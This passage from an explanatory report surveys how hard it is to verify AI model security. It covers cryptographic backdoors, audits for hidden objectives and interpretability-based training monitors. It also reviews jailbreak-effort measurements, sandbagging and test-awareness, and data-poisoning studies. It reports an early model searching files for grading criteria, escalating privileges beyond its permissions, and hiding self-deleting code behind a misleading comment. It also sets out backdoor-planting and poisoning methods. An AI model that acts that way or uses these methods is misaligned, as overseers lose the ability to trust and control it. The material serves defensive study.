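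Another approach is to build networks that are readable from the start. The network in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) has only five layers, represents each piece of text with 256 numbers and learned from simple children's stories. Its units specialise in sentence patterns, the states of characters and basic storytelling conventions. Its creators say that a network of that size can't represent abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. They see a way to build larger versions, but for now the method can't help a company protect a commercial model.

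### Why nobody can rebuild a model and compare

Users can rebuild an open-source program to check where it came from, but repeating a large model's training gives different weights even when everyone is honest. Much of the difference arises because computers round the results of decimal arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order can vary from run to run when thousands of chips share the work. Each difference affects the next adjustment to the weights, and the differences grow.

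Someone who spent a fortune retraining a suspicious model would therefore find differences everywhere and have no way of telling which ones mattered. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for full retraining, but Zingg and colleagues find that none yet works for the largest models.

| Method | How it would work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The developer records intermediate versions of the model, and a checker repeats some of the stretches between them | It is too fragile to offer a strong guarantee |
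| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer produces a mathematical certificate that the training followed the stated steps | It costs the developer too much |
| Verifiable training | An outside party repeats the training under conditions that make the results comparable | It works for models of about a billion weights and demands a lot of computing from the checker |
| Attested training | A protected area of the chip signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights | It works for small models and fine-tuning, and users must trust the chip's maker |

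Attested training looks the most promising of these. Chip makers have started to extend such protected areas from ordinary processors to the specialised chips that train models, and Zingg and colleagues think the technical limit may soon disappear. Users would then trust a hardware company instead of the model's developer, and would have to hope nobody finds a way into the protected area.

Even a perfect proof of this kind would show only that a certain process produced the weights. The process itself might be harmful, for instance because someone had hidden a backdoor in the data. Such a proof could also easily leave out the random numbers with which training begins. In 2022 four computer scientists showed that someone can hide a backdoor using those numbers alone.

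### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank checks the classifier on past cases and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it guarantee approval of any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last few digits of the amount requested. The company then sells this service to borrowers.

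The paper's definitions make precise what it would mean for the bank never to find out. Let h be a classifier that comes from honest training and answers +1 or −1. Let h* be one that comes from the dishonest procedure, which also produces the key. Anyone who holds the key can take any input x and efficiently compute a nearby input x′ for which h* gives the opposite answer:

h*(x′) = −h*(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the two kinds of classifier apart. More exactly, for every test D whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, the difference

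| Pr[D flags h] − Pr[D flags h*] |

has to be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the problem grows. The best possible test then does barely better than tossing a coin. In the weaker, black-box version of the definition, the tester may only submit inputs and look at the answers. In the white-box version the tester also gets the complete weights.

The first construction uses digital signatures, the technique by which a phone checks that an update really comes from its maker. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and nobody without the secret key can forge one. The attack goes as follows:

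1. The attacker takes any finished classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as digits that hardly matter, as a possible signature.
2. The attacker adds a small piece of network that checks the signature against the public key.
3. Ordinary inputs fail the check, because nobody produces a valid signature by accident, and the classifier answers as it did before.
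4. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message and writes the signature into the unimportant digits. The check succeeds, and the added piece of network dictates the answer.

This method can plant a backdoor in any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. No amount of testing the classifier's inputs and outputs will reveal the backdoor, and people who see some of the doctored inputs can't use them to make new ones.

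Someone who reads the weights carefully might notice the signature-checking machinery, because the first construction doesn't hide it, but even they could not construct an input that triggers it. So the first construction doesn't show that reading weights is hopeless, and the second shows this only for much simpler networks.

Those networks have a single hidden layer and use a method called random Fourier features. Their answer to an input x is

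h(x) = sign( w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)) )

Here each g is a list of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, and each b is a random shift. Training adjusts only the w's, which set how much each term counts. The attacker runs the training honestly on the correct data and tampers only with the random draw. The tampered g's look like ordinary random numbers, but multiplying any of them by the secret key gives a result very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding the key to an input therefore moves each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. Because every term changes sign, the total does too, and a rejection becomes an approval.

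To detect this backdoor, a reader would have to distinguish the tampered numbers from truly random ones. Earlier work had shown that this is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems to build codes that should withstand quantum computers. The paper also gives a similar construction for another type of neural network with one hidden layer. That construction relies on a different assumption, roughly that nobody can efficiently find a small, tightly connected group of nodes hidden in a large random network.

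Large language models fall outside this second result. Their training also starts from random numbers but then adjusts the weights in every layer, and the paper leaves open whether a backdoor in the starting numbers would survive that. The result also concerns a backdoor that the trainer hides deliberately. An accidental flaw may be much easier to find because nobody has disguised it. Even the theoretical backdoor has a weakness, since anyone who obtains both a doctored input and the original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

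The theorem rules out a detector that works on every network, since such a detector would break the cryptography. It also means that a client can't rely on proof that the company ran the agreed program on the agreed data. A dishonest company could supply that proof truthfully and still plant a backdoor through its choice of random numbers, so the client would have to control those too, for example by providing them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, which could reduce the danger without finding the backdoor. This helps only if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes to the input, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

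### Looking for a planted objective

In the best-known experiment on how much investigators can find in an actual language model, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up a contest. One group of researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit biases in the separate scoring models that often decide which answers earn a reward during reinforcement learning. They also trained the model not to reveal this aim. They then asked other teams, who didn't know the aim, to find out what was wrong with the model.

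The teams could question the model, use interpretability tools and analyse training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed. Four teams and one model are a small sample, and one failure can't show how much the weights and the data each contributed. But the result suggests that secrecy hinders auditors, even if publication doesn't make a model readable, because outsiders who can't see the data lack one of the most useful aids to interpreting everything else.

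A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Agents tended to stick with their first idea, but running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Success depended largely on interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the figures may overstate the agents' ability.

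AuditBench ran a similar test on a larger scale, and interpretability did less well. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. Using only ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% without looking inside the model. It had a second AI write openings for many texts and let the model continue them outside the usual chat format, where its training not to confess had less effect.

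Tools that read or altered the activations helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone on the models trained hardest not to confess. One tool that pushed the activations towards honesty made results worse in every group of models, because it often produced false confessions that the investigator wasted time on.

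An investigator can also miss a flaw despite having a useful clue. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The failure came as much from the investigator as from the tool. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a better one might have used the same evidence more effectively. However, the behaviours in AuditBench came from brief additional training, which tends to leave traces that are easy to spot. Flaws that develop over a whole training run could be harder to find.

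Investigators who can only talk to a model depend on what it writes. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an auditing agent that tried to identify biases planted in models. When the agent had no access to a model's internals, it did much better if the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias (the correlation was 0.79). This evidence may be getting weaker, since GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than its predecessor's, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

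### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to produce readable text about a model's internal state. The method trains two copies of a model together. The first receives a list of activations and writes a description of them. The second receives only that description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Both are trained to bring the reconstruction closer to the original, so the description has to carry information. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

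The researchers tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the change back into activations and added it to the model's own. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, which is decent evidence of a causal link, though such edits are much less reliable than edits to a program's code.

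The method has also found a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, well before any Russian appeared in the answer. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. Of the published cases, this is the closest to how curl's maintainers work, because a symptom led to a specific cause that somebody could correct.

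AI agents with the method also investigated the model from Marks's contest better than agents without it, and they could succeed without the model's training data. This weakens the earlier conclusion that auditors need the data, at least for this model. But the descriptions contain some made-up details. A description of a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, might include a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several words and confirm them by other means.

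Anthropic used an earlier form of the technique, along with sparse autoencoders, on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. The model's safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes the first large-scale use of such tools to monitor training. The researchers chose features connected with deception, cheating and similar concerns, and automatically flagged transcripts in which one of these features was unusually active. An automated process sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. One showed the model searching the file system for the criteria for grading its work.

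In another case, an early version lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to insert code into a settings file so that the code would run with greater privileges, and it wrote the code to delete itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave a plausible reason for the deletion, which was to keep later file comparisons tidy. But features inside the model that researchers had linked to strategic manipulation and concealment were active, and one generated description read "cleanup to avoid detection". A reviewer who had only the transcript might have accepted the comment. Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version.

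The internal evidence was harder to use when the researchers tried to change the model's behaviour. In one session, the model was searching a computer's memory for passwords and similar credentials. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it stop and refuse, while weakening the feature made it carry on with the task by ordinary means, without considering the search. Both changes prevented the bad behaviour, so an engineer could not have known from the feature's name whether to strengthen or weaken it. In other settings, strengthening a feature moderately made misbehaviour more likely, but strengthening it further made misbehaviour less likely.

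The researchers also could not trace most of the changes that post-training caused to particular features, partly because a feature's effects often shifted during training. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better than the interpretability tools, and anyone with access to the data could have done that.

These methods can support a claim that a particular problem exists, especially when two of them agree and an experiment or the training data confirms it, but not a claim that no problem exists. Anthropic monitored the model for concepts that somebody had thought to list, using an autoencoder trained on one layer. The natural language descriptions also cover one layer and leave at least a fifth of its variation unexplained. Researchers often have no right answer to check their results against. When Anthropic looked for unspoken signs that the model was treating a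 situation as a test, its two methods agreed only weakly on which situations showed them.

Schliesser compares the study of language model failures to air crash investigation, which also relies on incomplete evidence. Crash investigators have flight recorders and wreckage, and being unable to rule out a possible cause may be reason enough to guard against it. Schliesser says language models have no equivalent of the flight recorder, so people learn less from each failure. A developer could in principle save every activation from a failed session, and the Russian answers show that such a record can sometimes lead investigators to the cause. But the people harmed by a failure seldom have the activations or the training data. Unless the developer shares them, they have only the prompt and the answer.

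## Why can testing not show that a model is secure?

Developers who can't find a model's flaws by reading its weights can still test it by giving it inputs and examining the outputs. Testing finds many flaws, but it can't show that none are left, partly because there are too many possible inputs to try.

### Counting the inputs

A language model receives text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 (10⁵) tokens, there are 10⁵ possible prompts of one token, 10¹⁰ of two tokens and 10¹⁰⁰ of twenty tokens, which is about one sentence. A machine that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried roughly 4 × 10²⁶ prompts by now.

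Most of those prompts are gibberish, but leaving it out doesn't help much. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10²⁰ sentences, and the same machine would need about 3,000 years. Many models also accept prompts far longer than a sentence, and the number of possible prompts of a million tokens is a one followed by five million zeros.

Like a model, curl accepts more inputs than anyone could try. But its maintainers can read the code and see which inputs take the same path through it, so testing one input gives them some evidence about the others on that path. Testers can't read a model this way to work out which other inputs a result applies to. A model that refuses a request may answer it when it is worded differently, and tests will miss a backdoor triggered by one particular phrase unless they include that phrase.

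*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the difficulty in terms from logic. A single example proves that an exploit exists, but no finite list of passed tests can prove that none exists, because that claim covers every possible input. Mathematicians settled Fermat's Last Theorem, which also covers infinitely many cases, by proof instead of by checking numbers. Programmers have proved similar claims about some small programs. For a large model, such a proof would need an exact statement of what the model must never do and a way to reason about what its weights will do, and developers have neither.

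### What a clean run of tests proves

Testing can still put a limit on how often a model fails. Suppose it fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester picks n uses at random. The chance of seeing no failures at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The tester can find the largest p that would still give a clean run a 5% chance by setting the expression equal to 0.05. This gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 random tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the model fails less than 0.03% of the time. A rate just below that limit would still mean about 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The tester would need 300 million clean tests to lower the limit to one failure in 100 million.

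This sort of testing helps predict how a model will treat ordinary users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one such test, run before the model's release. OpenAI took past conversations with the older GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, rewrite the last reply in each, and graded the results automatically. It forecast that about 8.6 replies per 100,000 would break its harassment policy. When it tested GPT-5.5 the same way, the typical forecast was within a factor of 1.2 of the rate in real use.

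The calculation holds only if the tests come from the same pool as the real uses, and an attacker doesn't pick prompts at random. An attacker who finds one prompt that works can send it a thousand times or post it on a forum, and the model will fail nearly every time anyone uses it. That prompt may be so rare among all inputs that random testing would never have included it. The limit of 0.03% is therefore too low when someone is looking for failures on purpose.

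### A proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST, the American standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt, meaning every prompt that someone has written to get around the rules. Its scientist Apostol Vassilev had posted the argument online six months earlier, and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May. As Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, sets it out, the proof goes like this:

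1. An organisation has a policy that makes some prompts unacceptable. Its guardrails, from the cleaning of training data to the filters around the model, all work by computation. They can therefore be treated as a checker, a program that receives a statement with a proposed proof and accepts it only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.
2. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because adding harmless words to any one of them produces a longer one.
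3. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". Only finitely many programs are no longer than n, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
4. Now write a program that goes through all the unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first. It stops when the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and outputs that prompt. The program consists of a fixed set of instructions plus the digits of n, so if n is large, the program is much shorter than n.
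5. If this program ever stopped, it would have output a prompt that no program so short can output. It therefore never stops, which means that the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It resembles an old puzzle about "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twelve words". That phrase is itself an eleven-word name for the number.

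The five steps alone don't establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. They show that a checker can't verify certain facts about the length of programs, but a guardrail doesn't need those facts. A prompt can be plainly harmful even if nobody can prove how short a program that prints it might be. The policy also already blocks the prompts used in the argument. Vassilev moves from the unprovable statement to the successful attack in one sentence, and that step needs another premise, because a system that refuses every prompt has a finite set of guardrails and no jailbreaks. The missing premise is presumably that the system must still answer a wide range of honest requests.

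A second theorem deals with real models, which limit the length of a prompt and so have a finite number of possible inputs. In principle, somebody could list every prompt and mark each one as acceptable or not, but Vassilev notes that there are too many to go through with all the resources on Earth.

The paper's remarks about language support its conclusion better than the theorem does. Like the toxicology student and the poisoner, a student of cryptography and a thief may both ask how people break the encryption that banks use. If the developer wants the model to answer students, the thief can pose as one. Verse, metaphor and rare dialects make the purpose of a request even harder to recognise. These remarks explain why people keep finding jailbreaks, though they don't prove the paper's conclusion.

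Even if every model has a jailbreak, it might be very hard to find. Anyone can try to guess the key to an encrypted message, for example, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so guessing it is impractical. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a jailbreak, and told NIST that the aim should be to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford. The proof doesn't show how close developers are to that goal. Measuring this requires attacking real models and recording how much effort it takes.

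### Attackers who adapt

The result of such an attack depends heavily on who carries it out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had typically tested with a fixed set of known attacks or an automated attack not adapted to the defence.

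The team tailored its attacks to each defence. A program or a person proposed prompts, scored how close each came to working, kept the best and used them to write the next batch. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

Two of these defences try to stop prompt injection by keeping the model's attention on the user's request. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the request after any text that might contain hidden instructions. Attacks in a standard set of tests succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. More than 500 participants in the team's online contest also found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

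The enormous number of possible prompts doesn't protect a model, because attackers can use feedback to guide their search. One well-known automated attack uses about 256,000 queries to construct a 20-token string from perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, with each round of queries showing which changes helped. Nasr and colleagues consider even such methods slow and expensive, and say that skilled people routinely do better.

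The team deliberately gave the attacker a great deal of computing power and tested only whether each defence would fail, so their results don't show how hard these defences were to break. They think a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day's work on a cluster of chips can break it. That is a reasonable standard for someone who claims to have solved the problem, but a defence that fails it could still stop a criminal who has neither the chips nor the skill. The team also attacked each defence separately, whereas large developers combine several.

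Combining defences and testing them at length makes attacks harder, but it can't rule out that a new method will succeed. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an automated attack that beat Anthropic's filters. People had previously spent over 3,700 hours trying to break those filters and had fully succeeded only once.

### Hours of expert work

AISI, a government body that has evaluated leading models since November 2023, has the longest public record of how much effort a jailbreak takes. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, the kind that Anthropic's bounty scheme rewards. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, they had found one in every system they tested. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

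The effort needed to jailbreak a model had grown considerably, though. AISI tried to get two leading models, released six months apart, to help with the misuse of biology. An expert needed ten minutes and an already public method to jailbreak the earlier model, but more than seven hours and a new method for the later one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The main reasons for the improvement included real-time conversation filters, better training and faster fixes for reported jailbreaks.

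A comparison of two models can't establish a trend, and biology is the area that developers defend best. Xander Davies leads AISI's red team, which attacks systems to test them. He said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A developer can therefore truthfully report strong results in biology even if users can easily get the same model to produce other harmful output, such as insults.

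More capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In data from a public attack contest, AISI found that models' scores on a hard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Resistance seems to depend on how much work the developer puts into defence. This is fairly encouraging, because it means a company with weak safeguards can improve them without waiting for a scientific discovery.

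AISI needed about six hours to get hacking help from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star. The Decoder identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

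AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds before its release in July. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and jailbreaking did not seem to make the model any less skilled. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block them, but AISI expected to find similar ones if it kept testing. AISI's testers did have help that criminals don't. They could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of its policy and see the filters' decisions as they were made. An equally skilled outsider would probably have needed longer, though nobody has measured how much.

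### The same models against a fixed test

The American nonprofit FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the same month and found no universal jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations on each of four models, then 500 that experts had put together. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

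| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

A random sample can greatly understate the danger. For Gemini, fewer than 2% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those that experts chose, even though the experts hadn't tailored their choices to Gemini.

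A zero in the table does not rule out universal jailbreaks. Even if the 1,000 random combinations were a fair sample, by the rule of three up to 0.3% of all combinations, or 300,000 out of 100 million, could still be universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 is a minimum only for someone who searches in the same way, and it would have been higher if FAR.AI had tried more combinations and still found nothing.

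Timm and colleagues also left out all attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which AISI's experts are free to use. This probably explains much of the difference between the two organisations' results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 either, although AISI had found one in six hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's inside access and OpenAI's repairs before release may also have contributed to the difference.

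The difference between the models still matters. The building blocks that broke Grok for $58 failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so an attacker who relies on recombining public tricks will have a much harder time with those two. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that defences already exist for every weakness FAR.AI found and that other developers use them. It also calls the result "not a certificate of safety".

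OpenAI's own figures suggest further improvement. It spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. With the best one, the model initially solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. In tests with known prompt injections in search results and other tools, GPT-5.1 resisted 42% and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91%. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

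Some of these are fixed tests, and a developer that trains against known attacks should do well on them. They are still good evidence that old attacks no longer work. Together with AISI's results, they suggest that the best-defended models now stop most casual attackers but not a skilled team with a few days to work. A criminal group or a state could assemble such a team, and once the team had a working method, others could use it without the skill needed to find it.

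### What a jailbreak is worth

The harm also depends on what the attacker gains. Anthropic has proposed a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 (harmless) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to discover.

Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, that would have been a serious jailbreak. A jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell today scores zero because every security scanner already looks for it. The model does the same thing in both cases, so a count of successful jailbreaks is a poor measure of the danger without some idea of what else the attacker could have used.

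OpenAI also argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so a jailbreak that works on only a single request is of little use. This is why both companies concentrate on universal jailbreaks. The hacking jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 are more worrying than most because some of them worked throughout long tasks.

A severity scale is harder to apply when developers grade jailbreaks of their own models. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. Anthropic later said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1. That is useful, but like any clean test result it doesn't prove that no such jailbreak exists, and Anthropic wrote the definition of "critical"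 itself.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is also misleading if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Models can sometimes tell an evaluation from real use, and some can deliberately do worse on an evaluation when told to, which researchers call sandbagging. As of December 2025, AISI had not seen any model sandbag without being told to.

AISI also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would sabotage AI safety research when working as a research assistant. It found no confirmed sabotage in its main test, but in 3.2% of those runs the model showed signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. The figure was 9% in a second test, which checked whether the model would continue sabotage that had already begun. AISI therefore advised caution about how far the finding of no confirmed sabotage would apply to real use.

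Such signs are hard to interpret. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test of its behaviour in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may detect tests less often, or it may detect them without writing that down. Detecting a test also doesn't always help the model. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, it was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples.

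If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, this is probably a smaller problem for finding jailbreaks than for finding sabotage. An attacker can send the public version of the model the same text that worked in the laboratory. Still, a model that is more careful when an input looks like a test could make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Sabotage may involve no attacker and no telltale prompt, so testers have to create a situation in which the model might misbehave and hope that it responds as it would to a real one.

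Tests that replay past conversations, like the one OpenAI ran before releasing GPT-5.6, should be harder for a model to recognise as tests because the users' messages are real. But ordinary conversations contain few serious attacks, so a developer would have to replay an enormous number of them to learn much about how the model responds to such attacks.

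## How much must an attacker change to corrupt a model?

Tests can easily miss a backdoor, so it matters how hard one is to plant. An attacker can try to corrupt a model through its training data, a copy of the finished weights, or the memory of the computer that runs it. In experiments, very small changes have often been enough.

### Data that strangers can edit

A model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards, might train on 260 billion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 1,500 years to read them all. Developers use programs to clean the data, but Zingg and colleagues judge that neither people nor automated tools can inspect it closely enough to find everything an attacker might have hidden there.

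Much of this text comes from pages that strangers can change, such as Wikipedia articles. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism, but a data set keeps any vandalism that was on a page when somebody copied it.

Some developers release only a list of web addresses, because storing and publishing the pages would be expensive or legally risky. Everyone who uses such a list has to download the pages again, and the pages may have changed since a reviewer checked them. The owner may have edited a page or let the address lapse, allowing someone else to buy it. Carlini's team showed that an attacker could buy addresses on such lists. A publisher can protect users by listing a hash of each page beside its address. But even a harmless edit changes the hash, so users of an old list would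 have to discard many good pages.

Finding poison in a data set doesn't show who put it there. Zingg and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor in its own data and blame an unknown person on the internet.

### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. That would make large models safer than small ones. At 0.1%, a rate from earlier experiments, an attacker would need to plant 260 million tokens in the data for a 13-billion-weight model.

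In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. They chose this behaviour, which does little harm, because they could measure it without any post-training.

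The researchers measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant that the text was noticeably less coherent. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size tested, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. Since each model trained on roughly 20 tokens per weight, the poison made up a much smaller share of the data for the larger models:

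| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share that was poison |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035%, or 1 token in 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001%, or 1 in 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003%, or 1 in 330,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016%, or 1 in 620,000 |

The largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the same 250 documents still corrupted it. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

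The pattern also held for other behaviours and at another stage of training. The team continued the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and hardly at all on their share of the data. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned ones worked. The team got a similar result when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service.

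Nobody has published a test like this on a leading model, so the results in the table may not extend to one trained on, say, 10 trillion tokens, where 250 documents would be about 0.000004% of the data. Writing gibberish is also very simple to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the study doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading model something complicated, such as when to steal a user's files and where to send them. Souly and colleagues also left open whether a more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents, and whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

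### From a web comment to a trained model

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data. A stranger on the internet has no such access and can only post text where a developer might collect it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of that text would get through. They studied comments under web pages, and to avoid harming real sites they inserted their comments into saved copies. A planted comment has to pass three stages:

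1. The page must accept comments. The researchers found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that supplies most of the text in several public data sets.
2. The comment must still be there after a program has reduced the page to plain text. This happened 71.9% of the time.
3. The page must pass filters that check its format, language and quality. Only 5.5% of pages did.

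The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible for someone with software that posts automatically. It may take less work than that, because nearly all the failures are pages without comments, and an attacker who skipped those would have to post only about 6,300 comments.

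On the other hand, the estimate doesn't account for spam protection that isn't visible in a saved page, and it uses the filters of only one public data set. The target of 250 also comes from a different kind of poison. Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, mostly gibberish, whereas Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words and were placed on other people's pages. It is unknown whether 250 such pages would be enough.

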